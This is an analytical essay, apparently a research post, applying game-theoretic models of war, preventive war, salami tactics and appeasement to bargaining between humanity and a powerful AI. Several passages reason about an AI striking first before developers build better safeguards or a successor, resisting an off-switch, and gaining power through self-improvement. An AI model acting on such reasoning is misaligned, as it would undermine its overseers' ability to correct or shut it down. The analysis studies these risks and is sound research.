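A rapid shift in power is more dangerous because it leaves the declining side less time to arm, find allies or come to terms. Goldstein also cites the political scientist Jack Levy's argument that leaders treat a rival's rapid growth as a sign of how far ahead it will eventually be. Levy's examples of abrupt shifts that made war more likely include Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway in 1904 and Iraq's nuclear program, which Israel attacked in 1981.

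Goldstein's evidence for the first two trends comes mostly from studies published in 2020 and 2022. His evidence for AI improving AI is from 2023, and the leading laboratories have since begun using AI for most of their code and a growing share of their research. Inferring military odds from capabilities is harder. Scaling laws predict how accurate a model will be, but nobody knows how much a gain in accuracy adds to an AI's chance of winning a war. Goldstein makes a similar point when he argues that humans and AIs may misjudge each other's strength because test scores do not translate into chances of victory. Powell's condition assumes that both sides can see the shift coming. If they can't, humanity might fight over a shift that would never have happened, or fail to notice one that was about to happen.

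Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and ruling out recursive self-improvement by restricting AI systems' ability to improve other AI systems. He does not suggest a particular rate or say who would enforce the limit. In Powell's terms, a limit would reduce the shift in power on the left side of the condition. Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they can trade with humans, which would increase the right side by making peace more valuable.

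Whether humanity would have to fear a rising AI also depends on what the AI wants. Goldstein expects AI systems to seek more power and resources because these help with almost any goal. But he also cites a theory in which a rising power content with the status quo has less reason to renegotiate it. A satiable AI could be such a power, for the same reason that M has little to fear from the growth of S. The danger would remain if the satiable AI were the declining side. If it expected its developers to build better safeguards or a stronger successor, it would be in the position of S when M's odds are about to rise, and it might act before they did.

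### When keeping the peace costs more than a war

In the calculations so far, weapons cost nothing until somebody uses them. Powell shows that once each side has to pay for its defenses, war can make sense even if the odds of winning never change. A side must spend money on arms every year to deter its rival, but it can stop if it defeats that rival. A patient side may therefore prefer one expensive war to endless smaller expenses.

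President Eisenhower considered this possibility in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the United States would have to be ready at any moment to inflict greater losses on an enemy than the enemy could inflict on it. Bearing the cost of this readiness indefinitely, he wrote, would drive the country either to war or to some form of dictatorship. The government might then have to ask whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best available moment. He appears to have believed that deterrence would work but to have worried about its cost.

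Under Powell's condition for patient states, at least one side prefers war if the fraction war destroys is smaller than the sum of the fraction the two sides together spend on arms and whatever a side loses by letting its rival arm for an attack first. If that loss is negligible, two maximizers in the running example can together spend up to 0.2 of each harvest on arms. Each has a fight value of 0.4, so if they spend more, too little is left to satisfy both.

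M and S can bear a heavier arms burden. At even odds, M needs 0.4 and S needs only 0.1, which leaves 0.5 for arms. Even if S keeps its full 0.2, they can still spend 0.4 on arms. But the burden is also more lopsided, because M could safely disarm if it were certain that S wanted nothing more, while S can never safely disarm.

Having to guard that 0.2 could itself give S a reason to attack. Suppose S holds exactly 0.2 and must spend 0.03 of it on defense each year. Its utility is then 0.17/0.2 = 0.85. If S had a 90% chance of winning a war and could disarm after winning, it would do better by attacking, even if it wanted nothing from M except an end to the threat.

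### Whether rivals can negotiate the shift away

In Powell's model, rivals bargain over the harvest while the balance of power changes. Chadefaux asks why they would not bargain over power itself. A rising side whose future strength frightens its rival could give up some of that strength now. Its promises about the future would then be credible, because it would not become strong enough to gain by breaking them.

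In Chadefaux's model, two sides divide a territory and a stock of military resources over two periods. The division of the military resources, which have no other use, determines who would win a war in the next period. He proves that peace always holds in this model, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been.

Chadefaux finds many historical examples of such bargains. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept the navy at two-thirds the size of the British fleet to avoid provoking a preventive attack. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States scrapped ships from the fastest-growing navy in the world. After the Second World War, France and Germany placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority, which let Germany's economy grow while giving early warning of any attempt to rearm. Chadefaux suspects there are many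 more cases that historians can't see, because a state that expects others to resist its growth may quietly decide not to grow.

M would have good reason to make such a bargain with S. Suppose M's chance of winning a war will rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and S will attack unless M prevents the rise. If M gives up enough weapons to keep the odds even, it can keep 0.9 of each harvest and leave S 0.1, which is far better than the 0.4 it can expect from a war now. If M let its chance rise and S did nothing, M would eventually get 0.96, so M gives up only 0.06 of each harvest by making the bargain.

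However, M may not be able to give up power without also giving up what it wants. Chadefaux considers this case in a second model, in which the territory both sides want is also their source of strength. He suggests that China might not be willing to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbors. M cares about growth even more than a state does, and whatever it accumulates can become weapons later. In this second model, war can occur if the power shift is large enough and the two sides are not equally patient. War is most likely when the rising side is less patient, because it then cares too little about the future to make a large sacrifice now to protect it.

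Chadefaux describes other obstacles. Some sources of strength, such as training and knowledge, are hard to hand over. Others, such as a first nuclear weapon, come in steps too large for an exact compromise. A side that disarms to reassure one rival also becomes weaker against all the others. If M had a second rival that was also a maximizer, that rival could exploit the loss of every weapon M gave up to reassure S.

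Goldstein believes that the two sides could not compromise on an AI's right to improve itself, since permitting a limited improvement would also permit a limited shift in power. But under Powell's condition, peace can survive any shift that is smaller than the surplus. An agreement to stay below that level could be worthwhile, but only if each side could tell whether the other was keeping to it.

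Agreements of this kind also depend on who is in charge. A nationalist tried to assassinate the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi in 1930, after he signed another treaty limiting his country's navy. Powell gives a reason why leaders might choose a war that their country as a whole would prefer to avoid. Suppose M's ruling faction gets 80% of M's resources while it is in power and 20% if it loses power. The faction has an even chance of staying in power if there is peace, and is certain to stay if M wins a war. For these leaders, a peaceful share of x is worth 0.5x, and war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32, so they will fight if offered less than 0.64. If M faced another maximizer, which would concede at most 0.6, there would be a war. S could prevent one by conceding 0.64 and still have more than it needs.

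### How large and how fast a shift must be

A surprise attack also involves a shift in power, because a side that waits lets its rival strike first, with better odds. Powell shows that two patient maximizers can't settle if the advantage of striking first is large enough. If war destroys a fifth of what is at stake and forces are otherwise evenly matched, no division makes both willing to wait when the side that strikes first wins more than 62.5% of the time. With M and S, giving M 0.8 and S 0.2 always makes both willing to wait. Even if striking first guaranteed victory, M would win only the 0.8 it already has, and S would already be satisfied.

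Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) argue in *The Armed Peace* that such shifts are necessary but not sufficient for this kind of war. In Powell's model, a war eliminates one side, but Leventoğlu and Slantchev count 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 that ended without a total military victory. If both sides survive and the advantage of surprise remains, something else must have made peace possible.

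They therefore model war as a series of battles, with a chance to negotiate before each one. In their example, two identical rivals have 30 units of resources each and compete for a prize worth 12. Each battle costs both rivals one unit and carries an 18% risk that one side collapses. A side that attacks while the other is not fighting runs no risk of collapse. If neither side collapses, they make peace after 12 battles. Splitting the prize equally would then leave each with 24 units, less than either had at the start.

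Peace becomes possible only in the thirteenth period because only then can each side deter an attack. The advantage of surprise is the same in every period, so it can't explain the timing. From the sixth period on, peace would hold if both sides could credibly threaten to fight until one of them was exhausted. Neither believes this threat, because each knows the other would rather settle as soon as it could. By the thirteenth period, the war has destroyed so much that there is less to gain from a surprise attack, so the threat of a shorter war is enough to deter one.

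S could have particular trouble deterring M in this way. Once S has secured its 0.2, it has nothing more to gain from fighting, so M may expect it to settle early. A maximizer could more credibly threaten to fight on because it might still win more.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev show that a large shift may not lead to war, but a similar calculation shows that a slow one may. Powell's condition compares one year with the next, so it can miss the combined effect of many small changes. Suppose that the odds between two maximizers are even and that one side's chance of winning will rise by 0.03 a year for ten years. Each step is far below 0.25, but after ten years the rising side will be able to secure 0.64 of every harvest. With δ at 0.999, the declining side would average only 0.37 even if it received every harvest until then. It can get 0.4 by fighting now, so it fights. If δ were 0.9, those ten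 harvests would be worth far more to it than the later losses, and it would keep the peace.

The same is true of S if M sets the terms. In the earlier example, where M's forces grow by 5% a year, S's chance of winning falls by little more than one percentage point in the first year, but S will still attack at once if its discount factor is above about 0.976. If S is less patient, M can keep the peace by giving it a share that is generous at first and shrinks over time. Patience thus leads a declining side to attack because it cares about future losses, whereas in Thompson's model it leads a superintelligence to leave its victims something because it cares about future income.

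For the same reason, Goldstein's limit on growth might only postpone the problem. Slower growth would give both sides more time to reach an agreement or build defenses. But if the declining side were patient and expected its rival to keep growing, it would still have a reason to attack. To remove that reason, the limit would have to apply to the rival's eventual strength.

It is uncertain how often any of this happens. In a later survey, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell admits that the shifts his condition requires may seem implausibly large. The best statistical evidence he cites comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power tend to lock in their policies first, even when doing so is less efficient. He thinks this evidence has limited relevance to places without strong institutions, where a shift in power does not simply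 follow from the loss of a few seats. A study of 30 civil wars, chosen at random from 139, found that changes in foreign support for one side often came before the end of a war. This suggests outside help can shift power abruptly, but it is evidence about how wars end, not how they start.

Chadefaux notes that states rarely attack to forestall an imminent strike, and suggests this may be because they negotiate before the danger becomes acute. If he is right, the rarity of such wars is weak evidence of how often shifts in power create a risk of war.

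Powell gives another reason for doubt. A side that sees its rival growing stronger can move resources from consumption to arms and offset at least part of the shift. S would find this easy while it still had a surplus, but once it has given M 0.8 in exchange for peace, it can only add arms by giving up something it needs.

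## The view that each concession pays for the next demand

A settlement can shift the odds of war by itself, without an outside cause such as faster growth or a new invention. M can turn the 0.8 that S hands over into weapons, or into factories that make weapons, and then use the added strength to demand part of the 0.2 that S kept. If S keeps conceding, M keeps growing stronger and may end up with nearly everything without ever attacking.

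### Why a maximizer cannot promise to stop

Since M values its last slice of resources as much as its first, it will always want a larger share. If M promised to leave S's last 0.2 alone, it would have to pass up the same gain every year forever. M might make this promise sincerely, since it prefers the settlement to a war. But once S has made the concession, M has as much reason to ask for more as it had before, and a better chance of winning a war if S refuses.

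M will leave S alone only if it expects S to fight over the next slice and expects to lose more by fighting than the slice is worth. A promise changes neither expectation unless M can bind itself or someone else can enforce the deal.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a bargain of this kind in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It. Humans who can still shut down a young AI agree to let it grow into a superintelligence, and in return it agrees to spend a significant fraction of the universe's resources on a future that humans would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against such deals. The AI has a reason to agree only while humans can shut it down, and the deal takes that power away.

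Forethought largely avoids this difficulty because the payments it proposes are too small to help an AI much with a takeover, and developers could build a long record of making them. S, by contrast, would have to give M four-fifths of everything, which could easily decide the next war.

### A prize that helps to win the next war

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models two states dividing something that also makes them strong. Each year, one of them imposes a new division of a territory of size 1, and the other can accept it or go to war. The winner of a war eliminates the loser and holds the whole territory from then on.

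If the demanding side held x the year before, it wins a war with probability p(x). A new gain doesn't help it in a war over that gain, because it hasn't had time to turn the gain into strength. The gain starts to help the following year.

The demanding side asks for as much as it can get without a war. If it now holds x, its next demand x′ is the one that solves

(1 − p(x))/(1 − δ) − c = u(1 − x′) + δ × [(1 − p(x′))/(1 − δ) − c]

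u is the responding side's utility from its territory in one year, c is the damage it would suffer in a war, and δ is the discount factor. The left-hand side is its expected utility from fighting now. The right-hand side is its expected utility from accepting, which consists of a year of peace with its remaining territory and then the value of fighting next year at the new odds. The calculation uses the value of fighting next year, even though no war takes place, because next year's demand will again leave the responding side exactly as well off as if it fought.

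For example, suppose that each side starts with half the territory, p(x) = x, δ is 0.9, and war reduces the responding side's payoff by the value of holding all the territory for one year. If the responding side is a maximizer, fighting now is worth 0.5/0.1 − 1 = 4 to it. If it instead gives up a hundredth of the territory, it gets 0.49 this year. Fighting next year would then be worth 0.49/0.1 − 1 = 3.9, or 3.51 today, for a total of 4. The demanding side can therefore take a hundredth, but demanding more would start a war.

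A division x* is stable if the demanding side's best demand is to leave it alone. This is the case when

1 − p(x*) − c(1 − δ) = u(1 − x*)

The left side is what war is worth per year to the responding side, and the right side is what it gets each year if it accepts the division forever. If peace is worth more to it than war, it would lose by fighting, so the demanding side can take a little more. If war is worth more, the demanding side has to give something back.

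Fearon proved that the two sides never fight in this model if neither likes risk, the territory can be divided as finely as they want, and p(x) is continuous, which means that a small enough change in territory makes only a small change in the odds. The demanding side can then always find a demand that the other is barely willing to accept. It prefers making that demand to fighting because it gains everything the two sides save by not fighting.

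### Slices, tipping points and balances

With p(x) = x, no division is stable as long as war does the responding side any damage. In the example, the demanding side takes another hundredth every year, and after 50 years the responding side has nothing left. In general, the yearly slice is c(1 − δ)², so it is larger when war would do the responding side more damage and smaller when that side is patient. Near the end, the responding side prefers to give up its last territory peacefully because it would have almost no chance of winning a war and would still suffer the damage.

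This is *gradual concession*, and the method of extracting it has long been called "salami tactics". *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) recounts that Mátyás Rákosi used the phrase for how he had eliminated the opposition in Hungary, slice by slice. *Salami Tactics* (2021), a study of how states expand when a major war is possible, identifies four features: the two sides are rivals, the attacker acts first and leaves the victim to respond, each grab is limited, and the attacker may repeat it. The method appeals most when the victim would lose a lot by retaliating. In Fearon's model, it works because nobody can credibly threaten a war over a small enough slice.

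A state that knows more demands will follow is more reluctant to make concessions, but it may still make small ones. In the example, because territory affects the odds, the demanding side can take only a hundredth at a time, but it can keep doing so indefinitely. If territory had no effect on the odds, it could take a tenth at once and would then stop.

*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) considers a milder version of this fear, in which each agreement becomes the starting point for the next negotiation but doesn't affect the odds of a war. Negotiators who look ahead might therefore refuse concessions, even at the risk of a breakdown. But the model also has equilibria in which patient players lose almost nothing to conflict, provided that committing to a demand reduces their payoffs very little. If deals aren't linked in this way, players who commit to a demand always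 demand everything.

Whether gradual concession ever stops depends mostly on how much resources affect the odds of winning a war. Fearon uses *offense dominance* for the case where a small gain in resources changes those odds a lot, and *defense dominance* for the case where it changes them only a little. His definition of offense dominance leaves out the advantage of striking first, which other scholars often include.

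He first compares the two using straight-line odds, p(x) = ½(1 − b) + bx, where b is the gain in the chance of winning per unit of territory. The formula has a ceiling of 1 and a floor of 0. If both sides are maximizers, the stable division is

x* = ½ + c(1 − δ)/(1 − b)

With the same δ and c as before, setting b at 0.5 gives a stable division of 0.7. The two sides move toward it from any starting point, even if the demanding side starts with more than 0.7 and has to give some back. As war becomes less destructive or the sides more patient, the division approaches an even split.

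With b at 2, x* is still 0.4, but it is now a tipping point. If the demanding side starts with more than 0.4, it eventually takes everything. If it starts with less, it has to keep making concessions until it has 0.1 left, even though it chooses every division. It keeps that 0.1 only because the other side won't accept the losses of a war to take it.

Fearon argues that when offense is dominant, each concession weakens the side that makes it so much that it is even less able to resist the next demand. When defense is dominant, he argues, that side keeps most of its strength and values what it has left more highly, so it becomes more willing to fight.

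These patterns don't depend on one side making all the demands. Fearon proves similar results for any bargaining procedure that lets both sides fight instead of accepting a deal, provided that territory keeps moving in one direction. The procedure matters most when neither side would ever prefer war to the existing division, as when p(x) = x. In that case, whoever makes the demands can gradually eliminate the other, but a different procedure could produce almost any outcome.

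The historical evidence is thin. Fearon suggests that his model fits the long trend in Europe toward fewer and larger states, which some historians attribute to periods when military technology favored the offense. But the model contains only two states, and Europe had many. He also lists small states that fought rather than concede, even though they were almost certain to lose, including Finland in 1939 and Chechnya in 1994. They may have hoped for outside help or wanted a reputation for resistance, or their leaders may have had more to lose than their citizens did.

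### How far M can push a satiable agent

S violates Fearon's assumption that more territory is always at least slightly better. But Fearon notes that his no-war result needs only a weaker condition, that the two sides' utilities add up to at least 1 at every division, and M and S meet it. S can therefore serve as the responding side, as the limiting case of an agent that places almost no value on anything beyond 0.2.

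If S won, the war's destruction would not reduce its utility. If its other losses from the war are negligible when spread over the years, the value of war to S equals its chance of winning. A division is then stable when that chance equals S's utility from its share y. This utility is y/0.2 for shares up to 0.2 and 1 for larger shares.

Suppose first that p(x) = x, so that S's chance of winning equals its share. S's utility is higher than its share unless it has nothing or everything. With a share of 0.5, for instance, S is completely satisfied but would win a war only half the time. S will therefore always concede a little more instead of fighting, so M can eliminate it.

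This also happens quickly. With δ at 0.9 and equal shares at the start, M's first demand reduces S's share from 0.5 to 0.444. That loss is more than five times what the maximizer gave up in the earlier example, although S, unlike the maximizer, suffers no loss from war itself. S doesn't miss the territory, so it objects only to the damage to its future odds. The fifth demand takes its share below 0.2, and the fourteenth takes it below 0.01.

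Defense dominance helps, but much less than it would help a maximizer. Fearon suggests a family of smooth curves for the odds:

p(x) = x^a / (x^a + (1 − x)^a)

Defense is dominant when a is below 1, and offense is dominant when a is above 1. With a at 0.5, S has a one-in-three chance of winning when it holds 20% of all resources, the share it needs. Peace at that division gives S a utility of 1, so it still has a lot to lose by fighting. M can keep making demands until S's utility falls to its chance of winning. Both reach about 0.15 when S is left with about 3% of all resources.

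A maximizer in S's place would keep half. The table shows what each would end up with if M made every demand and the risk of defeat were the only downside of war for either side.

| Exponent a | S's chance of winning when it holds 20% | A maximizer in S's place keeps | S keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (odds always even) | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 41% | 50% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 26% | 50% | 0.2% |
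| 1 | 20% | whatever it starts with | nothing |

When the odds are always even, M can take all but 0.1, as in the single bargain with fixed odds. The lower figures further down show how much more M can take when its gains make it stronger. In the last row, the maximizer gives up nothing, because M could take slices from it only if war cost the maximizer something. S doesn't keep its full 20% in any row. It would have to be certain of winning to do so, because M stops only when war is worth as much to S as peace.

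If war destroyed a fifth of everything, the comparison at a = 0.5 would be less extreme. The maximizer would keep only about 33%, because the loss would matter to it, and S would still keep 3%.

S does so badly because it starts resisting too late. A maximizer values every slice, so it resists from the beginning, while it is still strong. S loses nothing it cares about until its share falls below 0.2, and by then M has most of the resources and twice S's chance of winning.

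None of this involves a war. Fearon calls the outcome efficient, meaning that nothing is wasted, and in a theory meant to explain wars, it can count as a success. But for S, the settlement has still failed. Suppose S agrees to a share of 0.2, expecting a utility of 1 every year. If M then makes every demand, S's utility averages only a third, with later years counted for less, which is the same as it could have had by fighting at the start. A settlement between M and S can therefore fail by breaking down into war or by M gradually eroding it while the peace holds.

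A more patient S loses its share more slowly but is no better off, because it also cares more about later losses. With p(x) = x, M needs five demands to reduce S from an equal share to less than 0.2 if δ is 0.9, and 47 if δ is 0.99.

S can't credibly promise to resist, which adds to the problem that M can't promise to stop. At x = 0.8 and a = 0.5, M would win a war two times out of three, so it would rather keep 0.8 than fight. If S could commit itself to fight over any further loss, M would leave it alone. But M knows that S does better by accepting a small enough loss than by fighting over it.

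### Who sets the terms

The result changes if S makes the demands. S can propose x = 0.8 every year, and M will accept because a war would give M only 0.67 on average. S then keeps its full 20% as long as the odds don't change for some other reason. S could demand some of M's share too, but it has no use for more than 20%.

A wide range of divisions lies between these extremes, and neither side would fight to change any of them. With a at 0.5, S prefers war only if its share is below 0.03, and M prefers it only if S's share is above 0.5. Fearon conjectures that all such divisions would be stable if both sides had to agree to any change, because the side that stood to lose could refuse. S's share of 0.2 would then be safe. But this requires that a refusal leave the division unchanged. If M can seize part of S's share, S has to start a war to get it back.

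Under offense dominance, even the power to set the terms may not protect S. If a is 2 and M holds 0.8 of all resources, M would win a war 94% of the time. If war destroyed nothing, M would rather fight than stay at 0.8, so S would have to keep making concessions. S could avoid this only by keeping at least half of all resources from the start, which is two and a half times what it needs. The damage war causes can offset this weakness. If war destroyed a fifth of all resources, M could never end up with more than 0.8 by fighting, however good its odds.

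If M made the demands under offense dominance, starting with 90% of all resources wouldn't save S. A maximizer in S's position could force M to give up more and more, but S wouldn't want more. It would prefer each small loss to a war, so it would keep conceding until it had nothing left. The surplus would protect S only if S were willing to fight for resources it had no other use for.

S might at least avoid handing over the surplus all at once. Sonin (2008), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, finds that when neither side can commit, a continuous stream of transfers appeases an aggressor better than a lump sum.

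### When one small gain makes the odds jump

Gradual concession requires each demand to be small enough to accept, but some gains can't be divided into small steps. Fearon imagines two states whose capitals lie on opposite sides of a river. Each can defend itself as long as the river divides them, but if one gets even a small foothold on the far bank, it can quickly conquer the other.

Suppose one state becomes slightly stronger and would now rather fight than accept the river as the border. The weaker state could satisfy it with a little land across the river if the stronger one would stop there. But holding that land would give the stronger state a further advantage and a strong reason to use it to demand more, so the weaker state prefers to fight now. Fearon mentions the Golan Heights, which command the land below them, as the kind of territory where this might happen.

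Land that can't be divided finely enough has the same effect. If the smallest possible concession is still a definite loss of strength, a patient enough state will refuse to make it. War then follows whenever the other side is dissatisfied, meaning that it prefers war to living with the present division for ever. For two equally efficient states, Fearon finds that war occurs when power is moderately unequal, but not when it is roughly equal or very unequal.

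In Fearon's model, a jump of any size can cause a war between patient states. Powell traces part of this result to the assumption that war does its damage only once, which makes the damage trivial compared with an endless future. If war instead destroys a fraction d of every future harvest, the result depends on who sets the terms. If the dissatisfied side sets them, a jump of any size can still cause a war. If the side that has to give ground sets them, only a jump of at least d/(1 − d) is sure to cause one. When war destroys a fifth of each harvest, this threshold is 0.25, the same as for a shift with outside causes. Ceding a river or a hill would presumably cause a smaller jump in most cases.

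A jump can also protect S by making its threat to fight believable. Suppose S has its 0.2 behind a mountain range and a one-third chance of winning a war. If δ is 0.9, S will fight if losing any more land would reduce that chance to less than about 0.26. M would get only 0.67 from a war, so it prefers to stay on its own side with 0.8. S is therefore safer with a border where giving up any land would sharply reduce its chance of winning than with one it could move a little every year. The same mountains would lead to war if M were dissatisfied with 0.8.

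Goldstein uses Fearon's result to argue that sudden gains in AI capabilities may be among the most dangerous, since rational rivals may be able to bargain through gradual ones. He also considers a deal in which an AI accepts an off-switch that would let humans prevent it from pursuing its goals at all. He thinks such deals are unusually hard to make because agreeing to one shifts power to the other side. With an off-switch, that shift does seem sudden, since a partial off-switch is hard to imagine.

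Goldstein sees the same difficulty in an AI's right to improve itself, but this case may be closer to salami tactics. If humans could permit improvements in small steps, Fearon's model implies that they might accept one after another without a war, and each would leave them less able to refuse the next.

### When there is a second victim

The side making demands in Fearon's model faces a single opponent. Che and colleagues consider an attacker with two potential victims. Each victim would rather surrender than fight alone, but would rather fight alongside the other than surrender. The attacker moves against one victim first, and the other sees whether that victim resists before deciding whether to join it.

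If an attacker moves against the first of two potential victims, and both know that it also wants what the second has, the second joins the fight. The first expects this help and resists, so the attacker can't conquer them one at a time unless it is willing to fight both. Such slicing succeeds only if the second victim isn't sure that it will be next, because the attacker may have had some special reason to go after the first. In Fearon's model, by contrast, slicing works even though the victim knows exactly what its rival wants.

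If S had neighbors, M's reputation as a maximizer could therefore help S. The neighbors would know that M could use what they owned too, so none of them could treat an attack on S as an isolated quarrel. But Che and colleagues model the conquest of a whole victim, not the loss of one slice. A neighbor that would fight to prevent S's conquest might not fight over a hundredth of S's territory, any more than S would. And if M were strong enough to profit from fighting all of them at once, their alliance wouldn't deter M.

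## The view that peace can be bought in instalments

S could hand over its surplus in small yearly instalments instead of all at once, and stop if M attacked. M would then have a reason to stay peaceful, because a war would end the instalments. S would depend less on M's promise to leave it alone.

### What a single payment buys

Suppose S holds everything and gives M 0.4, M's fight value at even odds, in exchange for peace. If M would have to risk that 0.4 in a war, it gains nothing by attacking.

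But M may have consumed the payment, or put it somewhere a war can't reach. It then risks nothing by fighting for the remaining 0.6. If war destroys a fifth of that, M can expect another 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24 from fighting and nothing more from peace. M therefore takes the payment and attacks, so S has no reason to pay. In *The Tyranny of Inequality*, Rajan and Zingales offer a more general explanation for why some peace treaties are never signed. They argue that parties who deal with each other repeatedly can't write a contract that covers everything.

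Jackson and Morelli (2006), in *Political Bias and War*, state that when nobody can enforce a treaty, a payment can keep the peace only if war is no longer worthwhile for the receiver once it has the money. Beviá and Corchón (2009), in *Peace agreements without commitment*, find that a single transfer often meets this condition, because it gives the receiver more to lose and leaves less to take from the payer.

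In the basic model, each side's chance of winning is its share of all the money spent on the war, and the winner takes whatever is left. Suppose that a rich country has 96 units, a poor one has 4, and any money spent on war is lost. If they fight, the best choice for the poor country is to spend all 4, and for the rich one to spend 16. The poor country then has a 20% chance of winning the remaining 80. Its expected payoff is 16, four times what it has, so it attacks.

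A gift of 21 prevents this war. The poor country then has 25 and can't gain by fighting, because each side would spend 25 in a war, leaving it an even chance of winning the remaining 50. The rich country keeps 75, whereas a war without the gift would have left it with 64 on average. But if the poor country had started with less than about 1.8 units, the rich country would have preferred to fight, because such a poor rival is easy to beat and would need a large gift to keep the peace.

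A one-off payment can therefore work if the receiver keeps it and would lose it if defeated. However, Beviá and Corchón's game lasts only one or two periods, so the receiver has little chance to demand another payment, whereas M could demand one in any future year.

### Paying a rival to wait

A series of payments can restrain even a receiver that spends each one at once, if it expects more. Shavell and Spier (1996), in *Threats without Binding Commitment*, show that this depends on whether the series has a known end. If a threatener would gain by carrying out its threat, nothing would hold it back after the last payment, so the victim refuses to make that payment. The threatener then has no reason to hold back after the payment before it, so the victim refuses that one too, and so on back to the first. If the series has no known end, the victim can keep paying, and the threatener holds back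 because it expects the next payment.

Sonin and his co-author Michael Schwarz extend this idea to payments that make the receiver stronger. In their model, an aggressor can start a war at any moment, and its rival can smoothly raise or lower the rate at which it pays. Let b be the current rate of payment and W(b) what the aggressor would get per year after a war that began when payments were at that rate. W rises with b because payments improve the aggressor's prospects. After a war, the payer also loses an extra L per year, which nobody receives.

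If both sides value every unit equally, the payer can always keep the peace:

1. By attacking now, the aggressor gets W(b) a year from then on.
2. By waiting, it gets only b for the moment, which may be much less.
3. But if the payments are rising, so is its strength, and a war started later would bring it more.
4. It is exactly willing to wait when b rises at the rate r × (W(b) − b)/W′(b). Here r is the discount rate, and W′(b) is the amount that W gains for each unit added to b.

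Schwarz and Sonin give the example W(b) = 1 + b/(b + 1). Starting from nothing, the payments rise toward about 1.62, where W(b) equals b and the aggressor no longer gains by fighting. With the usual discounting of later years, the payments average exactly 1, which is what the aggressor would have got by attacking at the start.

The payer would have lost 1 + L a year in that war, so it keeps everything that peace saves. At every later date, however strong the aggressor has become, the payer still loses exactly L a year less by making the remaining payments than by fighting. The aggressor can't insist on more, because it would rather accept a slightly smaller payment than start a war that brings it less.

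This result is much better for the victim than the one in Fearon's model, where small demands can eliminate the victim. Schwarz and Sonin's aggressor must start a war to take anything the victim doesn't hand over. If attacking would leave the aggressor worse off, its threat isn't credible and it gets nothing. S is therefore safer if its resources are hard to seize without a full-scale war.

Payments also work between risk-averse parties if the payments don't affect the balance of power. The payer gives a constant amount that the aggressor values as much as the gamble of war. In the running example, if the odds of winning a war stay even, S could pay M 0.4 every year and keep 0.6, three times what it needs.

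### When the price keeps rising

If the parties are risk-averse and payments strengthen the aggressor, there may be no stream of payments that both prefer to war. Schwarz and Sonin show this with an example in which each side's utility is −e^(−c), where c is its consumption, and the discount factor is 0.9. A war that begins when the payment is b gives the aggressor b + 2 in every later period and leaves the payer with −b − 2 − L, relative to its consumption before it paid anything.

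However much the aggressor receives, it could get 2 more by fighting. It will wait only if the payments keep growing. Because it is risk-averse, it places little value on extra strength in the future, so the payments must grow quickly, by (e² − 1) × 0.1, or about 0.64, per period. The payer's loss in each period is about 1.9 times its loss in the period before, while discounting reduces the weight of each successive period by only a tenth. Its total loss from paying is therefore infinite, whereas its loss from a war now would be finite, so it fights.

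If both sides were risk-neutral, payments would need to grow by only about 0.2 per period. They would still rise forever, but the payer would choose to pay because the payments would cost 2 on average, while a war would cost 2 + L.

Schwarz and Sonin connect the example to the economist Jack Hirshleifer's *Appeasement* (2001), which, as they describe it, concludes that the best policy toward a hostile rival that nothing will appease is to keep it poor, so that it has as little as possible if it chooses war. M gains nothing from S's suffering, so it isn't hostile in this sense. Some concession would appease it, but the concession required may grow beyond what S can bear.

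The utility function in the example has the same shape as the one Forethought recommends for AIs, and the two differ only by a constant when α is 1. But Schwarz and Sonin let consumption fall without limit, so utility has no floor. Forethought's AI can't have less than nothing, and neither can S, whose utility never falls below 0.

This floor is enough to rule out a failure of the same kind, provided that M and S are equally patient and S can control how fast M grows by adjusting its payments. Let p be M's current chance of winning and d the fraction that war destroys. Then:

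1. A stream that just keeps M from attacking gives it an average share of p(1 − d), its fight value.
2. S's average share is everything else, which is at least 1 − p.
3. S's utility from any share is at least as large as the share itself.
4. S's average utility is therefore at least 1 − p, which is all that a war is worth to it.

S may still end up with very little. Suppose S holds everything at first, and M's chance of winning rises steadily from 0.5 when M receives nothing to 1 when M receives everything. With a discount factor of 0.9, the payments that keep M waiting are as follows.

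| Time since payments began | M's share if war destroys a fifth | M's share if war destroys 2% | S's utility if war destroys 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 years | 0.36 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 10 years | 0.53 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 20 years | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 30 years | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Eventually | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.20 |

If war destroys a fifth, M levels off at two-thirds and S is always fully satisfied. If war destroys only 2%, S is satisfied for about 16 years, and then its share falls below what it needs. S still prefers conceding to fighting. At the start, the whole stream is worth 0.93 to S on average, compared with 0.5 for a war. By the end, S has a utility of only 0.20, but its chance of winning a war has fallen to 2%.

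Schwarz and Sonin's model may make the payer's position look easier than it is, because the aggressor's strength in the model depends on what it is receiving now, not on what it has saved. M would save and reinvest. If it grew quickly enough that way, it would be willing to wait even without payments, and S could no longer slow its growth by paying less. S would then face the kind of power shift that can make a preventive war worthwhile.

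### When one side is in more of a hurry

Hirshleifer's later paper with Boldrin and Levine, *The Slippery Slope of Concession* (2009), similarly shows that the likely loser of a war can always avoid it with a series of small concessions if the relevant facts are common knowledge and both sides discount the future at the same rate. Common knowledge means that both sides know the facts and know that the other does too. *How to win by concession and avoid unproductive conflict* (2009), an announcement from the journal's publisher, adds that the concessions must be finely divisible. Neither side has to believe that any concession will be the last.

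So a slippery slope of concessions doesn't have to end in war, but S could still give up a lot. Levine and Ohanian (2024), in *When to Appease and When to Punish*, point out that the 2009 paper does not study when deterrence might be the better choice.

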